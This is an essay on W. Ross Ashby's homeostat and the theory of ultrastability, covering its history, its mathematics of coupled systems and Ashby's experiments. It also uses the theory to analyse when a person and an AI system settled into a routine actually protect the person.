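# Ashby's homeostat and ultrastability as a model of coupled adaptive systems

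## What the homeostat was built to explain

The homeostat is an electromechanical machine that the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) completed in March 1948 at Barnwood House, a private mental hospital in Gloucester. It has four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet whose movements disturb the other three. When a magnet swings too far from its central position, its unit switches to another of its random electrical settings, and the switching continues until all four magnets stay within bounds. Ashby used the term *ultrastability* for this process of reaching a stable arrangement by discarding unstable ones. He built the machine in the early years of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It is also a simple model of a common situation in which several systems keep changing in response to one another and eventually come to rest together.

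### The kitten and the fire

Ashby wanted to explain learning. Physiologists had shown that the brain closely resembles a machine that obeys fixed physical and chemical laws. Psychologists had shown that animals behave in ways people call purposeful or intelligent. Some scientists thought these findings were incompatible. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) set out to reconcile them, using a kitten as his recurring example.

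A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it, dab at it with a paw, try to sniff it, or crouch and stalk it. The grown cat sits where the heat is moderate, moving nearer when the fire burns low and jumping away when a hot coal falls out. Nobody taught the cat the right distance, and the variety of the kitten's first attempts suggests that it wasn't born knowing it. Something inside the animal has changed. It is harder to explain why the change was for the better, since a random change to a complicated machine usually makes it worse.

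Ashby argued that heredity could not specify the details of the brain's organization. By the count of his day, a human being has about 50,000 genes and 10 billion neurons, far too few genes to specify every connection. An experimenter can also train the same dog either to salivate at a bell or not to, so heredity does not fix that response. Ashby also argued that good parts do not produce good behaviour by themselves. His example is an engine-driver who sees a red light and bends his elbow to close the throttle. If he crosses to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens it. The nerve impulse is identical in both cases, and whether it is correct depends on everything else that is going on. A designer therefore cannot build a well-behaved brain just by choosing well-behaved parts. The parts must also be correctly related to one another, and in a living brain this happens without a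 designer.

Ashby refused to explain an animal's behaviour by its later benefit to the animal, because that would assume what needs explaining. In *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, a set of lecture slides on Ashby, Di Paolo (2006) summarizes the method as treating the organism as a purposeless machine and its apparent purposes as something to explain.

### The basic terms

For Ashby, a variable is anything a pointer on a dial could show. The *main variables* of a system are the quantities an observer follows from moment to moment, such as a car's speed and its position in the lane.

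A system's *essential variables* are the quantities it must keep within limits to survive or to count as adapted. Blood pressure is one of the body's essential variables. A man whose systolic pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon be dead, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one has little effect on him. Ashby admitted that the difference between essential and inessential variables is one of degree, and he needed only a rough order of importance.

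*Feedback* exists where a thing acts on its surroundings and the surroundings act back. A cyclist pulls on the handlebar, the wheels move sideways under her, she starts to fall, the balance organs in her ears respond, and her muscles push the bar the other way. Many laboratory experiments deliberately cut this loop. In Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes, the bell makes the dog salivate, but the saliva has no effect on the bell. The loop is intact for a kitten near a fire, because every step it takes changes the heat on its skin.

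A system is at *equilibrium* if it stays as it is when nothing disturbs it. A cone balanced on its point is at equilibrium, though a small push would topple it. *Stability* is a stronger property. A stable system stays within some stated region after a disturbance, and in the simplest case it returns to where it was. A pendulum pushed to either side swings back towards the centre. Ashby remarks that a medieval observer would have said the pendulum seeks the centre. Stability in this sense is always relative to a specified region, so a system can be stable with respect to one region but not another.

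Ashby took the term *homeostasis* from the physiologist Walter Cannon. It refers to the way the body keeps its essential variables within limits, as when a chilled person shivers and the muscular work warms the body. Ashby applied the idea to learned behaviour. An experienced cat by the fire is adapted because it keeps its skin temperature within limits, which a kitten has not yet learned to do. He extended the point to houses, which keep the air at an even temperature, and to the springs of a motor car, which reduce the stresses on the passengers' bones. He defined adaptive behaviour as the behaviour of a stable system whose region of stability is the one in which all the essential variables lie within their normal limits.

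The definition is clear but narrow. Ashby himself asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes at Syracuse was better adapted than Archimedes. He replied that the definition suits simpler creatures and at least some of what people do. That concession is fair, and it will matter for any later claim that a person has "adapted" to a machine.

*Coupling* joins two or more systems so that the behaviour of each depends on the state of the others. Ashby's example is a bird chasing a butterfly. The bird's movements change what the butterfly sees and therefore how it flies, and the butterfly's movements affect the bird in the same way. Each animal's environment consists of the air and the other animal. Coupled systems need not share a common interest, since the bird may eat the butterfly.

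### Correcting a deviation, and changing the way of correcting

An ordinary thermostat is stable because it turns the heat up when bath water cools and down when the water gets too hot. This stability depends on a chain of details that a designer has to get right beforehand. Ashby lists six, including whether the temperature-sensitive capsule swells or shrinks as it warms, which way the swelling moves a lever, and which way the lever turns the gas tap. If one of these links is reversed, the thermostat heats the bath more as the water gets hotter, and Ashby notes that this could continue until the solder is at risk of melting. The thermostat cannot correct the fault because it acts only on the water's temperature, not on the arrangement of its own parts.

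Ashby restated the kitten's problem by asking what sort of thermostat, assembled at random, could rearrange its own parts until it held the temperature steady.

Ashby's answer requires two kinds of change. The main variables act on one another continuously under the machine's current settings. The machine also has *step mechanisms*, parts that hold one setting until a limit is crossed and then jump to another, as a fuse conducts steadily until the current is too great and then blows. Each jump alters how the main variables affect one another. If the new arrangement also drives a variable to its limit, another jump follows. Otherwise, the jumping stops and the arrangement stays. The machine can therefore replace bad settings and keep a good one even though no part of it contains information about which setting is correct.

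Ashby illustrated the difference with an automatic pilot. A correctly connected automatic pilot levels an aircraft whenever it rolls. Connected to the ailerons in reverse, it adds to every roll until the aircraft turns over. A homeostat connected in reverse would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing roll would make its step mechanisms change until they reached a setting that brought the aircraft level. Ashby offered this as a point of principle, since the homeostat would need a gyroscope and he thought it poorly suited to the job. The method works only if the aircraft survives the bad settings that come before the good one, and if there is a good one among those available. When Ashby applied the idea to living things, he added the matching condition that the limits that trigger a change must lie within the limits for survival.

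*The Thinking Machine* (Haug, 2016), a British Library article for general readers, describes the homeostat as running through its random settings for as long as its electrical output differs from zero. In Ashby's own account, however, the machine corrects small deviations as a thermostat would, without changing its settings, and searches for new settings only after a large deviation. If small deviations also started the search, the machine would discard good settings along with bad ones, because even a good setting takes time to bring a displaced magnet back.

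### The machine and the books

The theory is older than the machine. Ashby began a private journal in May 1928, while he was a medical student, and kept it until the year of his death; Haug reports that it runs to 25 volumes and 7,189 pages. He had been arguing the case in print for eight years by the time he had hardware to show. Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) lists "Adaptiveness and Equilibrium" in 1940, "The Physical Origin of Adaptation by Trial and Error" in 1945 and, among several papers from 1947, "The Nervous System as Physical Machine" in the philosophical journal *Mind*.

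Ashby built the homeostat to fit his definition of an ultrastable system and presented it as an independent test of his reasoning. Because the definition came first, the homeostat can show only that a device made to that definition behaves as he deduced it should. He relied on observations of animals to support the further claim that a brain is such a device.

The first design of the homeostat appears in Ashby's journal in November 1946. His daughter Jill writes in *Biography* that he moved to Barnwood House in 1947 as a research biochemist, to study the enzymes involved in electro-convulsive therapy. By her account, he and his laboratory assistant, Denis Bannister, built the homeostat in their spare time over about three months, from four surplus Royal Air Force bomb-control units, some valves and a set of liquid-filled troughs. On 16 March 1948, after wiring mistakes and a burn-out, Ashby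 wrote in his journal, "After all the trouble, it works." The University of Illinois Archives' *W. Ross Ashby* describes the homeostat as the first mechanical demonstration of ultrastability.

Ashby might never have built the homeostat if he had followed Alan Turing's advice. Turing, a mathematician, was designing an early digital computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), when he first wrote to Ashby in November 1946. Turing (1946) advised him to "do your experiments on the ACE, instead of building a special machine". He meant the suggestion seriously, and said of the ACE that he cared more about "producing models of the action of the brain" than about practical computing. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* quotes this remark to show how far his aims differed from those of his employers. Turing also thought that a digital machine, given suitable instructions, could try out variations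 of behaviour and accept or reject them in the way Ashby had described.

Ashby still built his machine with magnets, but he came to share Turing's view of the principle. In *Volume 11 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (Ashby, 1948), he wrote that the ACE could imitate the homeostat "if the operator knows the trick". According to the Archives Hub catalogue's summary of a later letter, he told Turing that the machine now existed and that he thought the ACE could imitate it. The two men agreed that ultrastability does not depend on coils and water troughs. If they were right, a computer simulation of the homeostat is as good an example of ultrastability as the original machine.

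Newspapers and radio programmes presented the machine as an artificial brain. In January 1949, *Time* magazine called it "the closest thing to a synthetic brain so far designed by man". Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named cybernetics, counted Ashby's idea among the great philosophical contributions of the day. At the 1952 Macy conference on cybernetics in New York, the audience doubted that undirected trials could account for anything as complex as learning.

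*Design for a Brain* came out in the same year. Ashby found writing difficult. He enrolled on a correspondence course in effective English in March 1949 and finished the manuscript in December 1950. The second edition, published in 1960, changed some of the vocabulary, replacing "step-function", the term for a part that holds a value and then jumps, with "step-mechanism". The change may be related to an error. An entry in *Volume 16 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (Ashby, 1952) notes a fault in the book that needs correcting, and the index lists a neighbouring item, on faults in the first "proof", under "Step-mechanism". The first edition also uses "absolute" for a system whose present state determines what it does next. It gives "state-determined" as an equivalent, and Ashby was using that phrase in his journal by February 1960.

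### The question for a person and an AI system

A person and an AI system can take the place of the bird and the butterfly. The person learns how to phrase requests, which answers to check and which jobs to hand over. Within a conversation, the system's replies depend on what the person has written, and over months its developer may retrain or replace it based on how people use it. These adjustments may eventually stop, and the pair is then at equilibrium in Ashby's sense. This raises the question of what equilibrium guarantees to each of them.

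Ashby's 1952 book does not discuss a person paired with an AI system, but its definitions show why such a pair could look stable while the person is being harmed. An observer might follow two main variables, how often the person consults the system and how often the person accepts its answers, and find both steady. Meanwhile something essential to the person, such as income, sleep, or a skill needed on the day the system fails, could be drifting outside its limits. In the homeostat, the observer would see such a drift, because the magnet position being watched is also the variable that triggers rewiring when it goes out of bounds. Nothing ensures the same for a person and an AI system, where harm to the person changes the arrangement only if someone notices it and can act on it.

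Testing the two separately would not settle the matter either because, as Ashby points out, two systems that are each stable alone may form an unstable whole when joined, and two unstable ones may form a stable whole. Even a mechanism that responds to the right quantities "promotes, but does not guarantee, survival", since a disturbance can be too strong for it. Firm stability may also have drawbacks. Ashby wrote in his 1948 journal that "Over stability just means slavery", near a note that too much stability brings rigidity and a loss of control over other systems.

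The guarantee may also differ between the two parties, and the difference can be described by which party is slower and which is weaker. The *slower party* has the lower adaptation rate, meaning that it changes its actions or settings less quickly in response to the other. The *weaker party* is the one with less power to change the joint arrangement, or the one whose essential variables trigger no change in that arrangement. The slower party need not be the weaker one. For example, a landlord who revises the rent once a year is slower than a tenant who rearranges the household budget within a week, but the tenant is the weaker party.

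Whether a person or an AI system adapts more slowly depends on the period considered. Within a conversation, the system changes its replies in seconds, while the person's habits take weeks to shift. Between model releases the order can reverse, because the model's learned parameters stay fixed while the person keeps finding ways around its faults. Throughout, the developer may be able to change or withdraw the system, and a person who has come to rely on it may have little say. A person who can easily stop using the system is in a stronger position, however slowly they adapt.

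The difference affects what would help. If the person is slower, changing the system less often would give them time to catch up. But if nothing in the person's condition can alter the arrangement, extra time only lets them adapt more fully to terms that someone else has set.

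## What the mathematics says about equilibrium between coupled systems

The variables that trigger each change determine whether harm to a person can alter a shared arrangement. Ashby's theory of ultrastability explains this relationship for machines, and most of it requires only diagrams of motion and a little algebra.

### Fields and critical states

The states of a system with two main variables, A and B, can be drawn as points on a sheet of paper, with one variable along each edge. While the settings stay fixed, the point follows a definite path from any starting position, and the full pattern of these paths is the system's *field*. If the system also has a step mechanism that can hold either of two values, each value gives A and B a different field, as if there were two sheets, one above the other. Some points on each sheet are *critical states*. When the point reaches one, the step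 mechanism jumps to its other value, and the point continues from the same values of A and B along the paths of the other sheet.

An observer who can see only A and B sees a machine that behaves regularly in one way and then, for no visible reason, regularly in another. Ashby thought this resolved an old dispute over whether a machine could be determinate, with its present state fixing what it does next, and still change its own organization spontaneously. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, Ashby (1947) opposed the common view that it could not. In *Design for a Brain*, he explained this in terms of fields. The whole system, including its step mechanisms, has one field, which never changes. The main variables alone have as many fields as the step mechanisms have combinations of values, so their behaviour can change without outside interference.

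The number of available fields grows quickly as step mechanisms are added. Ten two-valued step mechanisms provide just over a thousand combinations, and twenty provide over a million. In Ashby's example, a man who used ten fields a second, day and night, for seventy years without repeating one would need thirty-five such mechanisms.

A field is *terminal* if it does not lead the point from its current position to a critical state. An *ultrastable* system is a determinate system with so many step mechanisms that, in practice, it never runs out of new settings. It discards each field that leads to a critical state and keeps the first terminal one.

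Ashby's example has two main variables, and a ring of critical states encloses a region of their plane. In the first field, the path from the starting point runs outward until it meets the ring. A step mechanism then jumps and a second field replaces the first, but the path still leads outward and meets the ring at another place, Z. The third field contains a stable resting point where a system released nearby would settle, but the path from Z leads further out of the region, so a fourth field replaces it. In this field, the path from Z runs inward to a resting point, where the motion ends and the settings stop changing.

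What happened to the third field shows a limit of the method. The system tests each field only along the path that starts from the state it is in at the time. It can therefore reject a good field because it started in a bad state, or keep one that would have failed from a different starting state.

Ashby admitted a related flaw in his claim that a system with such a fence selects fields that are stable inside it. He said this was not rigorously true, because "a little ingenuity can devise fields of bizarre type" that are terminal but not stable. The point might circle forever just inside the fence, or it might come to rest right beside it, where a slight push would carry it over.

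Ashby relied on disturbance to remove fields whose resting point lies close to a critical state. If small random disturbances keep displacing the system, it will sooner or later reach the critical state and lose such a field, while a field with a more central resting point will usually survive. Across many such systems, the fields that last will tend to be those with a compact resting region well away from the critical states.

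Ashby used the same reasoning to explain habituation, the decline in an animal's response to a repeated stimulus. A large response drives the system to its critical states, which changes the setting that produced the response, while a small response leaves its setting unchanged. He cited George Humphrey's experiments on snails, which withdraw into their shells when someone taps the surface they are on. The snails soon stopped reacting to light taps but kept reacting to heavy ones. Fatigue would have produced the opposite result, since heavy taps cause more vigorous withdrawals. The experiments therefore rule out fatigue and are consistent with Ashby's explanation, but they do not establish it.

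A settled pair may therefore be stable, or it may only have been left undisturbed. Watching it at rest cannot tell the two apart.

### The veto

In the chapter on stability in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) explains that a whole is at equilibrium only if every part is at equilibrium under the conditions that the other parts impose. Each part therefore has a *veto*, meaning that the whole cannot be at equilibrium if any one part is not.

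A coupled system is at equilibrium exactly when each part is at equilibrium under the conditions set by the others. This follows because the state of the whole is a list of the states of its parts. If the whole stays as it is, no entry in the list changes, so each part stays as it is given the states of the others. Conversely, if every part stays as it is under those conditions, the list doesn't change. A single part that moves is therefore enough to prevent an equilibrium of the whole. A Nash equilibrium, in which neither party gains by changing its own action alone, has the same form, but here a part can prevent equilibrium whether or not anyone gains from its movement.

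The theorem requires only that a part does not move. A prisoner sitting still in a locked cell is at equilibrium under the conditions the cell imposes, so the veto is not a kind of consent.

Any part can block an equilibrium of the whole by moving, but it can reject an equilibrium *because it breaches a limit* only if the breach sets off a step mechanism. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby illustrated this with a case reported by Boyd and Nie. A girl of seven seemed healthy except that she felt no pain. When she was one year old, X-rays of her crooked arm showed a recent fracture and dislocation, yet she had not complained. On several occasions her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning unconcernedly against a hot stove. The injuries took the girl far outside her limits but did not change her behaviour, so her protection depended on someone else noticing.

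### A worked example with two variables

Two variables are enough to separate these powers. Let h describe a person and m a machine, each measured as a departure from its normal value, and let both have limits at plus and minus 1. Suppose that they change as follows:

dh/dt = e(−h + a·m + 1)

dm/dt = −m + b·h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which h and m change. The terms −h and −m pull h and m back towards normal. The number a is the strength and direction of the machine's effect on the person, and b is the same for the person's effect on the machine. The 1 is a steady outside pressure on the person, such as a heavy workload, and e is the speed at which h responds. These equations are about the simplest that will work, and nobody has fitted them to real people.

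At equilibrium both rates are zero. The second equation then gives m = b·h, and substituting this into the first gives h = 1/(1 − ab). With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the pair settles at h = 1.43 and m = 0.71. The equilibrium is stable whenever ab is less than 1. Here ab is 0.3, so the pair returns to these values after any disturbance. The veto condition holds because neither variable is changing, even though h is well outside its limit.

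Suppose that only the machine has a step mechanism, which changes b if m reaches a limit of 1. Starting from normal, m climbs steadily but only to 0.71, so b never changes and the person stays at 1.43 indefinitely.

If the person has a step mechanism that draws a new random value of a whenever h is beyond its limit, the mechanism makes a draw when h rises past 1. If it draws a = −0.6, the machine's effect opposes the outside pressure instead of adding to it, and the pair settles at h = 0.77 and m = 0.38, both within their limits. Any other value between −1 and 0 would also have worked, while any positive value up to 1 would have failed. If the mechanism draws evenly from −1 to 1, half the draws succeed, so it needs two draws on average.

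The person can also be safe without any power over *a*. Suppose the machine's own setting, *b*, changes when *h* crosses its limit. With *a* still at 0.6, a draw of *b* = −0.5 brings the pair to *h* = 0.77 and *m* = −0.38. Only the machine's setting changes, but harm to the person triggers the change. In both cases, the person is protected because crossing *h*'s limit changes a setting that affects *h*, whichever party holds that setting.

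### What speed changes

The speed e does not appear in h = 1/(1 − ab) because setting the first rate to zero makes the bracket zero, whatever number multiplies it. The speed also does not affect whether this pair is stable, so a person who responds slowly ends in the same place as one who responds quickly.

Slowness still affects how long the harm takes to show. If both variables start at normal, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 as before, h crosses its limit after about 2.2 machine response times when e = 1, and after about 170 when e = 0.01. Someone who tested the slow pair for 50 response times would find h at 0.42, well within bounds, and might conclude that the arrangement was safe.

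Ashby listed bad timing among the ways an ultrastable system can fail. If trials are too short, the system discards a good setting before its effects can show, and if they are too long, a bad setting can do serious damage. In coupled systems, a fair test has to last long enough for the slower system to respond, even if the faster one could start its next trial sooner.

Speed does not affect stability in this pair of equations, but it can in others. Suppose the person's variable reinforces itself, as a habit might, so that +0.5h replaces −h in the first equation. With a = −4 and b = 0.5, the equilibrium is at h = 0.67 and m = 0.33, within both limits and the same for every e. But it is stable only if e is below 2. Above that speed, h moves away from the equilibrium faster than the machine's response can bring it back, and both variables swing more and more widely.

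With three units, response speeds can determine stability even when nothing reinforces itself. Suppose the units form a ring in which the first pushes the second, the second pushes the third, and the third pushes back against the first. Each unit returns to its centre when left alone, and k is the product of the three coupling strengths. If the units respond at equal speeds, the ring is stable only when k is below 8. If one unit is ten times faster or slower than the other two, the ring stays stable until k reaches about 24. A ring with k = 10 therefore oscillates more and more widely when its units respond at equal speeds, but settles when one is ten times slower than the others.

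In all these examples, each variable reacts only to the present state of the other. If one party chooses knowing how the other will respond, the outcome can change, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium.

### The cost of searching at random

An ultrastable system needs very little design, but it takes longer to become stable. Ashby estimated that making an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables stable requires setting at least a thousand quantities correctly, whereas an ultrastable system of the same size needs about six items in its specification.

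Suppose that each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and let T be the average number of trials needed. The search always takes at least one trial. With probability 1 − p, the first trial fails, and the search starts over and needs another T trials on average. So T = 1 + (1 − p)T, which gives T = 1/p. If one setting in ten works, the search takes ten trials on average.

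Ten trials may be tolerable, but p, the chance that a random setting is stable, falls rapidly as the setting has to suit more environments. Ashby imagined a system in which each setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, so it has a one in a hundred chance of suiting two environments and a one in a thousand chance of suiting three. If finding a setting for one environment takes a second on average, finding one that suits three takes 100 seconds. Finding one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries, and Ashby considered success even at the millionth trial "equivalent to failure".

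Ashby compared three ways in which a system of a thousand variables could become stable, assuming each variable had a one in two chance of success in each second. If all thousand must succeed in the same second, the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If the variables are tried one at a time and each success is kept, the average wait is the number of variables divided by the probability, which is 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. If all the variables are tried at once, and each success is kept independently of the others, each variable takes 2 seconds on average and the last settles after about 11 seconds.

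The book gives 8 minutes for the successive search and half a second for the independent search. Neither figure follows from Ashby's own formulas, but the errors don't affect his argument, because the gap between half an hour and 10²⁹¹ centuries hardly depends on them.

Ashby's everyday illustration uses the last digits of passing cars' number-plates. It takes about 10,000,000,000 cars for ten consecutive ones to show 0 through 9 in order, but only about a hundred if one can wait for a 0, then for the next 1, then for the next 2, and so on (Ashby estimated about fifty). Crystals form in the same piecemeal way. A visible crystal contains billions of molecules and could never appear if they all had to fall into place at once, but each molecule can join a crystal that has already started.

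Ashby concluded that the brain cannot be a magnified homeostat. A child acquires a full set of adult skills within about twenty years, but a system that had to find one field providing all of them at once would never succeed. Ashby was sure that a fully connected network as large as a brain has practically no chance of being stable, though he did not know exactly how that chance falls as the network grows. Later researchers could examine that question by computer simulation.

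More time does not help if the available responses are too few. Under Ashby's law of *requisite variety*, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes that disturbances cause only if its own responses are varied enough. Suppose that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. If there are twelve disturbances and three responses, at least one response has to serve for four or more disturbances, which produce at least four different outcomes. The regulator therefore cannot get the same outcome every time, however it chooses its responses. The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls the law a very simple theorem with profound consequences. One consequence is that a person who can only accept or ignore an AI system's answer cannot correct for a dozen different kinds of error.

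### Loosely joined parts

Complete separation would make the search quick. If an animal consisted of many small, unconnected ultrastable systems, each could find its own stable setting and keep it while the others searched, so the whole animal's adaptation would accumulate. Some animals learn this way. Ashby cites Parker's experiments on a sea anemone, which at first took in both meat and scraps of filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials on one side of its mouth, it rejected the paper there. When Parker moved to the other side, the animal accepted the paper again and had to learn to reject it there too.

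A person's abilities are not completely separate. Ashby's example is a learner driver who can barely keep the car straight and veers towards the pavement whenever he tries to change gear. With practice, changing gear stops disturbing his steering. The two skills become independent for most of the journey, but he still has to coordinate them at a sharp corner, where he slows down and changes gear before turning.

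Ashby's remedy was a *multistable* system, which consists of many ultrastable systems loosely joined through their main variables. Each main variable stays constant for some of the time, as the pressure on a brake pedal does during a car journey. While the variables between two parts are constant, neither part affects the other, and each can settle on its own. The parts interact again when those variables change. Ashby argued that if only k of the variables are active on average, the system is about as hard to stabilize as a fully connected system of k variables, regardless of its total number of variables. This reduces the search for stability from 10²⁹¹ centuries to something like half an hour.

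Ashby also had to explain why such a system would adapt piece by piece when it could in principle adapt all at once. He compared it to a reaction between iron chloride, potassium chlorate and hydrochloric acid, which would need thirteen molecules to collide simultaneously if it happened in a single step. The reaction can also proceed through a series of simpler steps, the slowest of which involves only three molecules. The series is much faster and uses up the material before the thirteen-molecule collision can happen. In a multistable system, small independent adaptations likewise occur before the whole system can adapt at once.

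Loose joining also allows a system to keep an old adaptation while it acquires a new one. The homeostat generally loses its adaptation to one environment when it adapts to another, whereas a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two. Ashby worked out that an old adaptation survives only if, while the system is making its old responses, constant variables separate the parts active in those responses from any step mechanism that changed during the new learning.

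According to Ashby, each part of a multistable system adapts to the others exactly as an animal adapts to its environment. A person and an AI system could be two such parts. By his definition, however, a step mechanism responds only to the main variables of its own part, and its jump immediately affects only that part. That restriction matters a great deal for such a pair. Ashby gave every part its own step mechanisms, so each could keep its own main variables within limits. If one part has none, the others will not compensate, because nothing connects its limits to their settings. The machine that left h at 1.43 was in this position.

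Ashby considered a part, B, that deals with A at some times and with C at others. B's settings stop changing only when they are stable with both partners. As with the twenty environments, suitable settings become rarer with each added partner. If one setting in ten suits any given partner, only one in a million suits six. An AI model that serves many people with the same settings faces this problem to the extent that it finds those settings by random trial. A developer who can design the settings, or let them differ between users, can avoid much of the difficulty.

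### The assumptions behind the theorems

These results hold for any system that meets their conditions, but determining whether people or AI systems meet them requires empirical evidence, not just mathematics.

The broadest assumption is that systems come to rest. In a passage reproduced on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Ashby wrote that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection". *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* objects that some determinate systems never go to equilibrium. Certain chaotic systems that conserve their energy can pass through almost all of their possible states. The notebook proposes replacing "equilibrium" with "attractor", a set of states into which a system eventually settles, which may be a single resting point or a cycle. This change preserves much of the theory but weakens its promise, because two parties caught in a permanent cycle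 now count as settled even if each turn of the cycle takes one of them close to a limit.

Like the reversed automatic pilot, an ultrastable pair can settle only if a good setting is available. If no available setting keeps both parties within their limits, the pair will go on changing indefinitely.

Ashby had indirect evidence that living things adapt in this way. The biologist Herbert Jennings had directed a cloud of red powder at *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. At first it carried on as normal. Then it bent to one side, briefly reversed the current of water that it draws towards its mouth, and contracted into its tube. If the powder was still there when it came out, it contracted again at once, without repeating the earlier steps, and it eventually broke free and swam away. Ashby saw here the same process as in his machine, with one response after another giving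 way until the trouble stopped. The two are similar, but *Stentor* usually tried its responses in the same order, which looks inherited, whereas a random search would have no usual order.

Ashby also argued, more generally, that any organism that switches between regular ways of behaving must contain step mechanisms. Suppose that a drug slows a frog's heart in every test one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning. Some variable must have changed overnight, but it must also have stayed constant during each set of tests, or the results would not have been regular. A step mechanism behaves in this way, holding one value and then moving to another. Ashby conceded that direct evidence for step mechanisms in living tissue was "almost entirely lacking", and remarked that nobody, so far as he knew, had looked systematically.

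The argument shows that a hidden variable has jumped, but not that a breached limit caused the jump, which ultrastability also requires. Ashby therefore had to add the assumption that the organism adapts by trial and error, making new trials only when something irritates it.

An AI system may give a person answers of one regular kind all week and answers of a different but equally regular kind the week after. By the pharmacologist's reasoning, something that had been constant has changed. The developer might have been responding to complaints, in which case harm to users does change the system, or might have made a cost-saving change that it would have made anyway. The user can't tell which happened, but only a response to complaints gives the pair anything like ultrastability.

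### Good organization is relative

Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, argued that no organization is good in an absolute sense, because one that is good in one context, or by one criterion, may be bad in another. *Design for a Brain* gives the example of a compound microscope, which reverses the usual relation between hand and eye. If the object appears too far to the right, the viewer must push the slide further right to centre it. A beginner is clumsy at the microscope because of years of well-organized movement elsewhere, where the new habit would be just as unhelpful.

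The equations for h and m behave in the same way. With b = 0.5, setting a = −0.6 keeps the person within limits, but if b changes to −0.5, the same setting returns h to 1.43, which is outside them. Whether a setting is acceptable depends as much on the limits as on b. If the limits were ±1.5, the original setting of a = 0.6 would have been acceptable, and it always kept m within the machine's limits.

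In the same paper, Ashby argued that no system can really organize itself. By a system's organization he meant the rule that takes each of its states to the next. If the rule seems to change with the system's state, a fuller rule covers both kinds of behaviour and has not changed. If an outside input changes the rule, the system has not changed it alone. If the source of that input is counted as part of the system, a single unchanging rule again covers the whole. *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes him as saying that a machine S can appear to be self-organizing only by "being coupled to another machine x". In the homeostat, the magnets correspond to S and the step mechanisms to x.

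When a person and an AI system seem to be improving how they work together, the corresponding x might be the person's growing judgement, a developer who studies complaints, or a developer who studies how often people come back. Under each, a different arrangement would count as good, and the changes would stop at a different point.

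## Experiments on the four-unit machine

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby printed pen tracings that recorded the homeostat's magnets and switches while he reversed its connections, tied its magnets together and trained it. The tracings show which unit adjusts when a coupled system settles, and whose limits trigger the adjustment.

### The circuit of one unit

Each unit turns the position of its magnet into an electric current. In front of the magnet is a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage in the water changes steadily from one end to the other. A wire on the magnet dips into the water and carries the voltage at that point to a triode, a valve in which a small voltage controls a larger current. When the magnet is central, the valve passes exactly the current that the rest of the circuit supplies, and the unit has no output. When the magnet moves off centre, the valve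 passes more or less than that, and the difference becomes the unit's output. The output is roughly proportional to the magnet's deviation, and its direction depends on which side the magnet is on.

Each unit sends its output to the other three. Each incoming current passes through a commutator, a switch that sets its direction, and then a potentiometer, which lets through a chosen fraction of it. The current then flows through a coil beside the unit's magnet, pushing the magnet one way or the other. Each unit has three coils for the other units' currents and a fourth that can carry its own output back to it. Each of the sixteen coils has its own commutator and potentiometer, so the machine has thirty-two hand settings.

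Under some hand settings, the magnets move to the centre and resist displacement. Under others, they swing outwards faster and faster, which Ashby called a runaway. To make the machine ultrastable, he added switches that send the incoming currents through a uniselector instead of the hand controls. A uniselector is a stepping switch, here with 25 positions, each with its own fixed electrical components. Ashby took the components' values from a table of random numbers published by the statisticians Fisher and Yates, so he did not pick them to suit any task. The four uniselectors give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, though some have the same values.

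A unit's uniselector moves only when the unit's own magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre. At that angle, the output current is strong enough to close a relay, an electrically operated switch, which powers the coil that moves the uniselector. These angles are the machine's critical states. A separate device regularly interrupts the coil's circuit, so the uniselector moves one position every two or three seconds while the magnet stays that far out. Trying all 390,625 combinations at that rate would take between nine and fourteen days.

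The machine's only randomness is in the values Ashby wired into it. A uniselector moves to its next position rather than drawing a new value by chance. The four magnet positions and the four uniselector positions together determine what happens next, so anyone who knew them and the wired-in values could in principle predict a whole run. The real machine didn't match its equations exactly. In the index to Ashby's 1948 journal, the entry "Homeostat works" is soon followed by others on measuring friction, a possible bias, and how well the machine's behaviour matched its settings.

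### Reversing a connection

One, two or three units also form an ultrastable system, and Ashby began with one. He fed its output back to its own magnet through the uniselector. A single unit is stable if the current pushes the magnet back towards the centre and unstable if it pushes the magnet further out. The first uniselector setting made the unit stable, so the magnet returned promptly when Ashby pushed it aside. He then reversed the connection between output and input. The same setting now drove the magnet outwards past its critical state, and the uniselector moved once. The new setting happened to suit the reversed connection, so the magnet came back. When Ashby reversed the connection again, the uniselector moved four times before it reached a stable setting.

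Both results are unremarkable if half the values on the uniselector suit a given connection, because the average number of moves is then two, and four or more are needed one time in eight.

In the next run, two units acted on each other. Ashby controlled the effect of Unit 1 on Unit 2 by hand, while Unit 1's uniselector controlled the effect of Unit 2 on Unit 1. At first the pair was stable, and an upward push on magnet 2 also sent magnet 1 up. Ashby then reversed the effect he controlled. Both magnets ran past their critical states, and Unit 1's uniselector moved once and reached a stable setting. An upward push on magnet 2 now sent magnet 1 down, because the uniselector had reversed the effect of Unit 2 on Unit 1, which compensated for Ashby's reversal. When he reversed the effect he controlled again, the uniselector needed three moves to restore stability.

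Only Unit 1 changed its settings in this run. Magnet 2 also crossed its limit, but this could not change the link into Unit 2, because Ashby held that setting by hand. The pair is stable only if the two units' effects on each other have opposite signs, so that a push travelling round the loop comes back in the opposite direction. Ashby had fixed one sign, so Unit 1 had to adapt by changing the other, and Unit 2 then returned to its centre.

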